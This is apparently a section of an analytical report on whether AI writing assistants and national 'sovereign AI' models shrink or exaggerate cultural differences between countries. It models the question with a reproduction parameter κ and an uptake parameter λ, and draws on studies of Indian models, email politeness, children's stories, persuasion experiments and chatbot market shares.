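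Each model in Zhang and colleagues' study learned from many countries at once, but a government would more likely tune a separate model on its own country's data. Such a model might reproduce the national average well and still give everyone the same answer. In 2024, Xu, Leng and colleagues compared the two approaches by training Llama 3 on its own answers to prompts that named a country. One model for 18 countries scored 67.3 for alignment, separate models scored 66.8 and the untuned model scored 66.2. Separate tuning had no advantage in that test, which did not measure variety within countries. Zhang and colleagues also did not test tuning on ratings, which might affect variety differently.

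### Models built for India

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained on Indian languages for Indian users, including Sarvam-M, Nanda and Krutrim-2, with six global models such as GPT-4o. The tests included questions about values, including 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, and about practices, such as whether it is acceptable to eat with the left hand.

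The Indian models were no closer to Indian norms than the global ones, and some were further from them than the global model they were built on. The average American's answers were closer to Indian values than any Indian model's were. Leftover American values therefore can't fully explain the models' errors, because a model that answered like the average American would have done better.

Prompts intended to bring out Indian values barely helped. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortage of Indian cultural material, particularly in pretraining. The models in their study are older and mostly much smaller than those Daryani and colleagues tested, so newer Indian models may do better. Still, the study shows that a model's national label and local language are weak evidence that κ is near 1.

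The researchers also had 115 Indians use suggestions from an Indian or a global model to write about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and to email a boss asking for a holiday. Both models' suggestions could make the writing more Western or more exotic. An exotic description of Diwali, for example, might read as if written for tourists. It would exaggerate some differences from the West and lose the ordinary way one Indian would mention the festival to another.

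### Politeness disappears first

An assistant influences people mostly through the text it writes, which opinion surveys don't measure. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026), five open models rewrote emails, social media posts and news articles containing features of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English. A model told to make a text more professional might turn "Kindly do the needful" into "Please complete the task".

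The models removed 71.5% of the politeness markers, such as "Respected sir", 56.3% of the distinctive grammar and 37.1% of the distinctive vocabulary. If American writers use none of these features and the models add none, the share that remains is a rough estimate of κ relative to American English. That gives about 0.3 for politeness, 0.4 for grammar and 0.6 for vocabulary.

These were general models with no instruction to respect local usage. Asking them to preserve the writer's cultural voice reduced the average loss by 29%. But in the model Navneet and colleagues examined most closely, the instruction also increased the share of cases in which a marker survived but lost its meaning, from 8% to 23%. For instance, "kindly" could remain as ordinary politeness but no longer suggest respect for a superior, a loss that counting words would miss.

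The Japanese apologies from the email experiment are politeness markers too, so a general assistant may be especially likely to drop them. But the study covered only varieties of English and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models writing in Japanese could behave differently.

### Stories with the names changed

A model can also make a text's setting too obvious. Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, asked five models for children's stories on 125 topics, each for a child of one of 193 nationalities. A program trained to guess the intended nationality was nearly always right about GPT-4o Mini's stories, but it did no better than chance once the researchers hid the 11% of the vocabulary most closely associated with each nationality. For the other models, the share that had to be hidden was between 9% and 17%.

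The hidden words were mostly names, foods, sports and places. The same opening sentence used the name Timmy for America, Arjun for India and Julien for France, and children loved to play baseball, cricket or hockey depending on the country. Some of these words were stereotypes, and for 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the stereotypes were offensive on average.

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models put local words into a shared template. With those words hidden, stories for different nationalities overlapped at least 70% as much as stories for the same nationality. But the overlap was small in absolute terms. Two GPT-4o Mini stories on the same topic, with local words hidden, shared only about 2% of their four-word sequences. The study also didn't compare the models' stories with ones by human authors, so it is unclear how much the plots of children's stories differ between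 countries. The evidence that surface details are stereotyped is stronger than the evidence that the plots are too similar.

*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, gives another hint that models exaggerate differences between countries. It describes research on eight models and 170 countries. The models treated food as almost unique to each country and missed the ingredients and dishes that neighbours share. However, the researchers compared the models with what 80 people expected, rather than with what people eat. Those people also thought national dishes varied a lot between countries, so this is weak evidence that κ is above 1.

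Such stories could make Indian stories look more different from French ones, because every Indian hero is called Arjun and plays cricket. But if the plots and morals are the same everywhere, what children learn from stories would become more alike.

### Do different companies' models write alike?

National assistants can preserve differences between countries only if they differ from each other. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended English prompts. The average similarity between answers from different companies' models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case.

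These scores come from software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that two texts share 80% of their content. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two answers to the same question will look fairly similar. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models are more repetitive than this baseline, but by less than the raw scores suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

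The original study had no human answers for comparison. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared human answers with those of 23 open models in 13 languages. The average similarity between answers to the same prompt was 0.657 for two people, 0.750 for two different models, and 0.857 for two answers from one model. Switching models thus adds some variety, but less than asking another person would. Assistants from several companies may therefore be equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources.

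Some of the similarity between different models' answers may be due to length, since the models' answers were about four times as long as people's. Davey and colleagues found that length made little difference to the similarity of repeated answers from one model, but they did not check its effect across different models.

The exception was Basque, in which people's answers resembled each other more than models' answers did. The models' greater variety isn't necessarily a good sign, because the better a model was at a language, the more repetitive its answers tended to be, and some small models looked varied only because they produced nonsense. Better models for small languages could therefore also give more uniform answers.

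Tuning doesn't seem to remove the similarity in models' answers. The Aya Expanse models, which their developer tuned for many languages, gave less varied answers than other models in most languages. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, models from several companies converged on the same answer about trusting foreigners after training on the same survey. None of these studies measures how alike assistants would be if they were tuned separately for different countries, such as Japan and India.

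### Keeping up with changing values

An accurate assistant can become inaccurate as its society changes. Daryani and colleagues compared each model's picture of a country with survey rounds going back to about 1999. When the prompt gave no year, the best-matching round was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6 for GPT and 7 for Claude.

In the earlier example, acceptance of homosexuality in Hong Kong rose by 0.15 over about two decades. If that change was steady, a model whose picture of Hong Kong was seven years out of date would underestimate acceptance by about 0.05. By the earlier calculations, a constant delay like this would slow changes in norms without stopping them. It would hold back fast-changing countries more than slow-changing ones, which would delay both divergence and convergence.

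The real lag could be shorter. The study matched each model to the closest past survey, so a model could appear to be behind the latest survey but never ahead of it, and random errors would look like a delay. The lag could also be longer, because the latest surveys were themselves several years old in most countries.

The models' average errors also didn't all make countries resemble their past. GPT, Claude and Qwen placed countries too far towards self-expression, the direction in which most countries had been moving. Qwen's error was the largest, at 0.118 units, more than a quarter of the average country's distance from the centre. Yet GPT, Claude and Gemini also made countries slightly too traditional. An assistant could therefore speed up changes in people's views on tolerance and personal choice while slowing changes in their views on religion and obedience.

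Models were worse at describing how countries had changed. For ten countries that had changed steadily in one direction, they reproduced between 45% and 68% of the change. The shortfall came mostly from describing the past as too similar to the present, so it doesn't mean that today's drafts are out of date by the same proportion. For four countries where little had changed, including Russia and Colombia, the models showed somewhat more change than had occurred.

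The models rarely reproduced a change of direction. Six countries, including India, Japan and South Korea, had reversed course, but a model turned sharply at the right time and covered at least half the real distance in only 4 of 24 cases. If models also miss future reversals, an assistant could keep nudging people in a direction their society has abandoned until developers update the model.

The study tested only one version of each model, so it can't show how quickly updates correct such errors. Estimating retention (β) would require asking successive versions the same questions.

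### Where κ probably lies

The evidence supports different values for different traits and methods. Some entries in this table are judgements, because the studies behind them did not compare the size of the models' differences with the size of real differences between cultures.

| What the model reproduces | Method | Likely κ |
|---|---|---|
| National averages on survey values | Prompt naming the country, 2026 models | About 0.6 to 0.9 |
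| National averages on survey values | One small model tuned on many countries' answers | Probably below 0.5, and near 0 in some models |
| Indian values | Models trained on Indian languages, 2025 | Probably well below 1 |
| Politeness markers in non-American English | General model, no cultural instruction | About 0.3 |
| Distinctive vocabulary in non-American English | General model, no cultural instruction | About 0.6 |
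| Names, foods and sports in stories | Prompt naming the nationality | Probably above 1 |
| Plots and morals of stories | Prompt naming the nationality | Unknown, perhaps below 1 |

Most of these values are below 1, so today's models are more likely to shrink national differences than to exaggerate them, except for recognisable symbols such as food and names. If uptake (λ) is 0.5, the formula for retrained national assistants implies that countries would end up about 0.7 times as far apart as their preferences when κ is 0.6, and about 0.9 times as far apart when κ is 0.9.

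None of these studies measures κ for the style of a nationally tuned assistant's own drafts, which matters most in the email example. Researchers could measure it by having assistants from several countries write the same workplace emails in their own languages, scoring the drafts for indirectness, and comparing the differences between countries with those in real employees' emails. They would need to repeat the test with each new version of the assistants, because a small exaggeration could grow if the assistants learn from emails they helped to write.

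## How far people adopt an assistant's style and views

Even an assistant that badly misrepresents a culture changes little if its users rewrite everything it suggests. Experiments suggest that uptake (λ), the weight users give the assistant, is high for the text of an email, lower for the words people use afterwards, and lower still for their opinions a month later.

### Emails to a boss in Japan and the United States

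In the experiment by Sakai and colleagues, full-time employees wrote three emails, in Japanese or English, to a boss they had supposedly worked with for years. One email asked for leave, one objected to a new way of collecting data, and one turned down extra work. Everyone wrote the first email alone. For the other two, they could click a button to get a draft, which was direct for one email and indirect for the other. They could edit the draft, submit it unchanged or ignore it. The main analysis covers the 86 Japanese and 89 American participants who opened both drafts.

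The researchers counted hedges, apologies, polite forms of request and similar markers per 100 words. When writing alone, Japanese participants used more of them than Americans did. With the direct draft, the count was lower than in unaided emails, by 3.70 for Japanese participants and 0.53 for Americans. With the indirect draft, it was higher by 0.23 for Japanese participants and 4.90 for Americans.

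Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts in an unfamiliar style influence people more than drafts in their own style. But participants kept most of both kinds, with between 87% and 95% of the words in the finished emails coming from the drafts. Americans kept about the same share of each, and Japanese participants kept slightly less of the drafts in the unfamiliar style (87%, compared with 90%). The larger shifts therefore seem to come from the greater distance between the draft and the writer's own style. People who keep nine tenths of any draft will move a long way towards an unfamiliar style and hardly at all towards their own, even if they are equally open to both.

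Emails written from the same draft should have scored about the same in both countries, because they shared most of their text. These shifts therefore suggest that the gap between the two countries was between 3 and 5 markers without AI. The last column of the table assumes it was 4.

| Drafts | Change in the gap between Japan and the US | Gap if it was 4 without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries get the direct draft | −3.17 | 0.8 |
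| Both get the indirect draft | −4.67 | −0.7 (Americans slightly more indirect) |
| Each gets the draft that matches its own style | +0.76 | 4.8 |
| Each gets the other's | −8.60 | −4.6 (Americans much more indirect) |

A shared draft in either style nearly removed the difference between the countries, while matched drafts preserved or slightly increased it. The population model predicts this when λ is close to 1.

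The slight increase may be due to how the researchers picked the drafts. They generated 54 with three AI models and chose the pairs with the strongest contrast. Across all 54, drafts from Japanese prompts had only 2.7 more markers than drafts from English prompts. If the gap between real writers was 4 markers, ordinary drafts would reproduce about 70% of it. Matched drafts from an ordinary assistant would then probably make the two countries somewhat more alike.

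#### Variety within each country

Sakai and colleagues compared averages and did not report how much emails varied within each country, but one of their results suggests that this variation shrank a lot. When one participant's unaided email had one more marker than another's, their emails written with the same draft differed by only about 0.07 markers on average, after adjusting for nationality, scenario and other factors.

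Some of that would have happened without AI. A person who happened to apologise a lot in the first email would probably have apologised less in the next, which was about a different situation. The researchers would have needed a second unaided email from each person to separate this effect from the AI's. They plan to share all 771 emails, so others could at least measure how much the spread fell.

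The experiment also made uniformity likely, because everyone with the same task and draft style saw identical text. A real assistant writes from each user's instructions, so its drafts would vary more. Participants also had little reason to spend time on a draft that was good enough, because the emails didn't go to their bosses, though the website asked whether they were sure they wanted to send it.

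Keeping an assistant's draft does not mean that a person's norms have changed. Among Japanese participants, 49% said the indirect draft felt more natural and 19% said the direct one did, but they kept most of both drafts. Among Americans, 30% found the direct draft more natural, 22% found the indirect one more natural, and 40% found them equally natural. Many people therefore submitted text in a style they did not prefer, and the experiment did not test how they would write afterwards without help.

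### Indian and American writers

People keep less of an assistant's text when it offers a few words at a time. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. About half received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

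On average, Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions in a task and Americans 19%. Accepted text made up 53% of the Indians' writing and 42% of the Americans'. Indians also edited suggestions in more of their tasks and saved less time per suggestion, perhaps because the suggestions suited them less.

The AI suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike. On a similarity score with a maximum of 1, Indian and American texts on the same topic averaged 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Similarity also rose within each country, by about the same amount in both. The paper's statistical tests of these differences treat almost 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, so the results are less certain than its statistics suggest.

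A program trained to guess each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5% when they wrote with it. On the leave emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time on those emails. If everyone had moved equally towards the assistant, differences within and between countries would have shrunk together, and the program should have done about as well as before. The drop suggests that the difference between the countries shrank more than the differences within them. The Indians' higher uptake may explain this, since the assistant's default style was already close to American writing.

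Writers resisted suggestions about content more than suggestions about wording. When people wrote about a favourite public figure, GPT-4o almost always suggested a Westerner first, but no Indian participant wrote about that person. Sushi was the favourite food in three essays by Indians who had suggestions and in none by Indians who didn't, but the groups were too small to show a change in taste. People who wrote about Diwali with AI kept to the subject, though they often gave fewer details, such as which goddess the family worships, and made more general remarks about family and happiness.

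### Using AI for ideas or only for wording

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) directly tested this difference between content and wording. They asked 318 native English speakers and 326 people with 34 other native languages to invent metaphors for things such as the most boring class they had ever attended, and to explain each one. One group worked alone, a second saw five AI-generated metaphors before writing, and a third invented their own metaphors but received AI suggestions for the explanations.

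The table shows how similar the metaphors in each group were to the group's average. Higher scores mean less variety.

| | Native speakers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggests only explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |

In one experiment, second-language writers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers when both worked alone. With AI-generated ideas, both groups' metaphors became less varied, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. However, the experiment doesn't establish that second-language writers lost more variety, because the size of the AI's effect did not differ significantly between the groups.

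People who used AI only for the explanations kept nearly all the variety in their metaphors. But when the researchers compared the metaphors and explanations together, both uses of AI made people's texts more alike. Help with wording made the prose more uniform but left people's ideas varied. Similarly, contestants on Kaggle wrote more similar code without converging on the same strategies.

In the two AI groups, 84 of the 228 second-language writers chose to work with the assistant in their native language, and an AI then translated their answers into English. Their metaphors were the most varied of all. This offers some support for assistants that work well in local languages, but the writers who chose their native language may have differed from the rest in other ways.

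Writers also have a reason to accept an assistant's ideas. Readers who did not know which metaphors involved AI rated those by writers who were given suggested metaphors as more fitting and better explained. If colleagues and bosses judge emails the same way, they will reward people for accepting ideas, which is the kind of use that reduces variety most.

### Words that people go on using

People can paste an assistant's text into an email without changing how they speak. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) looks for an effect on speech in unscripted podcasts. Its latest version covers 824,634 English-language episodes up to April 2026.

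They identified words that ChatGPT added disproportionately often when it edited people's writing, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". They then estimated how often podcasters would have used each word if ChatGPT had not existed, based on other words that had followed a similar trend before its release. Just over a year after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than expected, and in about 30% more business and education episodes. Its use did not increase in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and eight became rarer, though only 13 of the rises and two of the falls were statistically clear.

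Podcasters could have picked up these words from articles or from each other, so the researchers also ran a randomised experiment with 496 native English speakers. In a guessing game, a chatbot described pictures using one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Three minutes later, after some unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

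Each participant saw a randomly chosen synonym, so the difference of about 35 percentage points estimates λ for word choice at roughly 0.35. When participants had to choose between the two written words, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time and the other 37%, and the difference gives an estimate of 0.26. People influence each other's vocabulary to a similar degree in conversation, as Yakura and colleagues note, but one model can talk to millions of people.

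Nothing is at stake in choosing between "mug" and "cup", and the test came only minutes after people used the chatbot. A Japanese employee deciding whether to apologise to a boss has more at stake, and many more years of practice. Months of repeated use could have a larger effect than a few minutes, but no experiment has tested this for politeness.

The podcasts don't show that speech has become less varied either. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, points out that a word can spread without replacing its alternatives. Speech becomes more uniform only if people use fewer of the alternatives, and Yakura and colleagues found no general decline in the words that ChatGPT avoids.

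### Opinions after writing with a biased assistant

Assistants can also affect what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested arguments for one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards.

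*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this to other topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of them. If they would have been about two points away on average without the suggestions, λ was a little under 0.25.

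Warnings about the bias did not reduce its effect on people's views. About three quarters of the participants who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The suggestions also had more influence when they came from the assistant than when they were shown as ordinary text, which suggests that writing with them helped change people's minds.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation of how assistants influence writers, based on interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers read and judged the assistant's suggestions instead of thinking up ideas themselves. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, but the assistant had influenced which ideas they considered.

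People respond similarly when they aren't writing. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* found that people who saw an AI-generated summary at the top of their search results shifted their views towards the summary's position.

In that 2025 experiment, a summary halfway down the page changed attitudes less than one at the top. AI answers affect even simple judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer 33% of the time.

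#### How long the change lasts

Much of an assistant's effect on opinions fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to change their minds on a political issue. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the initial change in opinion remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found a larger initial effect that persisted less. AI models moved people's agreement with a policy by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, more than champion debaters did, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted participants again. The models' advantage seemed to come from how much information they provided. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters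 who had practised against it.

Changing someone's opinion also doesn't reliably change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the kinds of conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

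In all these persuasion experiments, researchers told the models to take a side. An assistant that drafts a request for leave makes no argument about hierarchy, so it probably affects values less.

### People who refuse

Some people don't want an assistant's help. In the email experiment, 97% of the Japanese participants opened both drafts, compared with 64% of the Americans. Americans who opened neither often said they wanted to sound genuine or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. The reported shifts overstate how much a whole workforce would change, especially in the United States, because they leave these people out.

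Scientists show a similar pattern. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) followed 71,133 scientists who published in English every year from 2023 to 2026. It counted scientists as resistant if fewer of their abstracts looked AI-assisted than expected given their field, country and earlier work. The resistant share fell from 52.9% in 2023–2024 to 37.2% in 2026. Resistance lasted longer in English-speaking countries, and longer in mathematics and physics than in computer science or business.

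The measure can't distinguish people who use AI from people who have come to write like it. A resistant scientist may also have no objection to AI but write well enough without it. That would help explain the difference between countries, since native English speakers gain less from help with English.

Others avoid only the words that reveal AI use. Podcasters used "delve" less after mid-2024, and in a general sample of podcasts its use eventually fell 35% below the level expected without ChatGPT. For this word, λ had in effect become negative. Han suggests that a word can spread until people recognise it as typical of AI, and that speakers who use it then seem formulaic or inauthentic. But OpenAI's newer models also used "delve" less at about the same time, so we can't tell from the podcasts how much of the decline was deliberate.

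This avoidance only partly protects variety. People have to notice a word before they can avoid it, and "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more common than expected. People who avoid AI-sounding language may also all drop the same words. If Japanese employees came to see five apologies as a sign of AI, they might apologise less than they did before assistants existed, which would bring their emails closer to American ones.

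### Plausible values of λ

The table converts these results into rough values of λ. The estimates for opinions assume that people start half the length of the scale away from the position the AI argues for.

| What people adopt | Evidence | Approximate λ |
|---|---|---|
| Text, from a full draft | Employees who opened both drafts | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| Text, from a full draft | All employees offered drafts | At least 0.86 in Japan and 0.60 in the US |
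| Text, from short suggestions | Indian and American writers | 0.53 and 0.42 |
| Word habits, minutes later | Picture game with a chatbot | 0.26 to 0.36 |
| Habits of politeness, months later | None | Unknown |
| Opinions, immediately | Biased writing assistants and persuasive chatbots | About 0.25 |
| Opinions, at a later follow-up | Persuasive chatbots | 0.04 to 0.1 |
| Values such as respect for rank | None | Unknown, probably below the figures for opinions |

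The second row counts people who did not open both drafts as having used none, although some opened one. The share of text that comes from an assistant is also only a proxy for λ, since changing a few words can alter the tone of a whole email.

Nearly all these figures come from a single session, while people may use an assistant every day for years. Suppose each conversation moves someone a quarter of the way from their current opinion to the assistant's, and 40% of any change survives a month. With one conversation a month, the person would eventually be about 14% of the way from their original opinion to the assistant's just before each conversation, and 36% just after. With one a week and the same rate of forgetting, they would be about 52% of the way before each conversation and 64% after.

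That is probably too high for opinions, because a chatbot that persuades by providing information has less new information to add each time. Habits of wording may build up more easily, since they depend on repetition rather than new arguments. A trial could test this by giving employees assistants that draft in different styles for several months, then comparing the emails the employees write without help.

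## Which assistants people use, and who shapes them

The experiments on uptake measured what happens when someone uses an assistant. The effect on a whole country also depends on how many people there use one and which one they use. By late 2026, many governments were promoting national AI models, but most people outside China who used a chatbot used an American one.

### What people use

InternetUA's *Частка ChatGPT на ринку ШІ вперше опустилася нижче 50%* (2026) reports estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower for May 2026. ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Google's Gemini 662 million and Anthropic's Claude 245 million. The Chinese assistant DeepSeek had at most 5% of the market. All seven assistants in the article serve more than one country.

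ChatGPT's share had fallen below half for the first time, to 46.4%. But the three user counts all imply a total of about 2.4 billion, so someone who uses two assistants is probably counted twice in these shares. ChatGPT looks much more dominant by sessions. In November, Edaily's *클로드 20배 성장했지만…챗GPT, AI 챗봇 이용량 81% 독주* (2026) put it at 81.2% of sessions on six leading chatbots.

*How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026) analysed web traffic in countries that belong to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. It found that people who visited chatbots other than ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini almost always visited at least one of those three as well. Regular users of a national assistant therefore probably also read text written by American ones.

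South Korea is a good test because it has strong technology companies of its own. *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑* (최, 2026) counts the users of each mobile app in October 2026. ChatGPT had 18.76 million users, 44% more than a year earlier, who spent an average of 163 minutes a month on it. Claude had about 2.1 million. A-dot, the assistant made by the Korean company SK Telecom, had 1.07 million, 42.5% fewer than a year earlier.

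These figures leave out people who use a chatbot in a web browser, and they undercount Gemini, which many people reach through Google's main app. Estimates also vary between research firms. For September, the firm behind these figures counted about 18 million ChatGPT users in Korea, while another counted 24.7 million, according to ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개* (2026). Neither problem would change the ranking.

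A-dot has about 5% of the users of the four apps that 최 lists, again counting people once for each app they use. Suppose it reproduced what is distinctive about Korean style exactly (κ = 1), while the American assistants had κ = 0.7. The average κ, weighted by use, would be 0.715. With an uptake (λ) of 0.5, Korea's distance from the world average would settle at 0.78 times the original, compared with 0.77 if people used only the American assistants. A perfect national assistant would need a third of all use to raise the average κ as much as improving the American assistants from 0.7 to 0.8 would.

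#### How many people use any assistant

The table uses Microsoft's estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, as reported in InfoQuest's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026) and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). λ is assumed to be 0.5 for users and 0 for everyone else.

| | Share using AI | Average λ for the whole group |
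|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% | 0.37 |
| Singapore | 64.3% | 0.32 |
| South Korea | 40.6% | 0.20 |
| United States | 33.0% | 0.17 |
| Japan | 24.7% | 0.12 |
| Thailand | 13.4% | 0.07 |
| World | 18.8% | 0.09 |

AI use varies enough between countries that a shared assistant could create cultural differences where there were none. In the earlier example, where everyone prefers an indirectness of 6 and the assistant writes at 4, the Emirati average would fall to about 5.3 and the Thai average to about 5.9. The gap would close as Thai use caught up. Some of the cultural change that researchers measure in these years may therefore reflect which countries got the technology first.

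### Five national programmes

Governments mean different things by "sovereign AI". *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Europe mostly wants to keep personal data at home, that the Middle East and much of Asia want a local industry, and that smaller economies fear a foreign supplier could cut them off. A government can meet all of these goals with a model that still writes like an American.

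**Saudi Arabia** adapted a foreign model. HUMAIN, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, released humain-m3 to researchers in September 2026. 王 (2026) explains in *大模型出海有新模式！沙特基于MiniMax底座，打造本土阿拉伯语大模型* that humain-m3 is based on M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax that anyone can download. Further training was a serious attempt to change the model, using more than a trillion tokens (pieces of words) of Arabic, far more text than a few hundred thousand example conversations.

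Accounts differ on who did this training. 王 writes that HUMAIN's team adapted the model, but HUMAIN (2026) announced that it had commissioned the model and that MiniMax had delivered it. This matters because whoever chooses the Arabic texts decides which Arab culture the model learns. The model averaged 89% on seven Arabic benchmarks covering areas such as comprehension, local knowledge and truthfulness. These scores show that it knows about Arab culture, but not whether it would advise a Saudi employee as a Saudi colleague would.

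**South Korea** wants its own AI models, so the government is running a contest between teams of companies. It plans to give the three finalists, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, more chips for AI training, and will choose two winners in early 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*.

*독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reports that benchmarks counted for 40 of the second round's 100 points, outside experts for 35 and users for 25. The experts also checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence. One benchmark covered the Korean language, maths, safety and other skills, but no part of the contest compared the models' values with those of Koreans. The closest thing to a cultural test was a vote by 185 members of the public, chosen to match the population by age and sex, which counted for only 10 points.

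Votee AI, a private company in Hong Kong, has a model that works in Cantonese. Its founder, Pak-Sun Ting, told Gordon that schools, hospitals and the police use Cantonese, so AI that can't work in Cantonese is useless to them. Votee trained the model for about $250,000. Many language communities could afford a model at that price, though it would be far less capable than the largest assistants.

**Indonesia's** Sahabat-AI comes from the telecoms company Indosat and focuses on Indonesian languages. **Qatar** states the most explicitly cultural aim of the five. Gulf Times' *AI and cultural identity* (2026) describes an effort to develop models that reflect the nation's identity. The main step so far is an agreement between the Qatar Foundation and the American company Scale AI to train students and do joint research on AI ethics, Arabic and culture. The article also lists a shortage of Arabic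 training data among the main obstacles.

More programmes are likely. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) counts over 60 countries with a national AI strategy, though only a handful have paid for computing power to match. It advises most of them to adapt foreign technology and build only in areas where they are strong. This makes economic sense, but it would leave many national assistants built on the same few underlying models.

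App rankings may understate these models' future reach. Ting expects governments to be the main customers for sovereign AI. 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* that Upstage plans to bring its model to the public through the Korean web portal Daum. Someone who fills in a benefits form with a national model's help may not have chosen the model or know its name. An institution that people depend on could influence them more than an app they can delete, as with the two German states.

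### Shared foundations

If several countries adapt the same base model, what remains of the base in each assistant makes the assistants alike. Suppose local training moves a model a share w of the way from the base model's style to the country's own:

assistant = (1 − w) × base + w × country's style

When we subtract one country's assistant from another's, the base model's contribution cancels and w times the real difference between the countries remains, so κ = w. With w = 0.7, the assistants of two countries that are 2 points apart differ by only 1.4 points. Better local data raises w, but κ reaches 1 only if the assistant keeps none of the base model's own style.

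Using different base models can instead widen the gap between countries. Suppose two neighbouring countries have average indirectness of 6 and 6.5, and again let w = 0.7. If both use a base model that scores 4, their assistants score 5.4 and 5.75, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.35. If the second country instead uses a base model that scores 6, its assistant scores 6.35 and the gap nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.95. A region split between American and Chinese base models could therefore drift apart for reasons unrelated to local custom. This effect may be small in practice, since models from American and Chinese companies write in fairly similar ways.

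Chinese companies now supply many of the models that other developers build on. 王 cites a report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in which Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year and overtook American ones for the first time. Developers may download a model, try it once and drop it, so this is weak evidence of what the public uses. But American companies are also building on Chinese models. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash as examples and warned that removing the models later would take years.

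Chinese influence abroad thus works differently from American influence. Few people outside China use a Chinese chatbot directly, but many may use a product built on a Chinese model. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) notes that Saudi Arabia is also pursuing major American technology partnerships, so its citizens may use both Chinese and American models.

Even a separate base model may not be fully independent. In distillation, developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which can pass on the stronger model's phrases and judgements as well as its skills. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If distillation is common, an Arabic assistant built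 on a Chinese base model could still pick up some American habits through that model.

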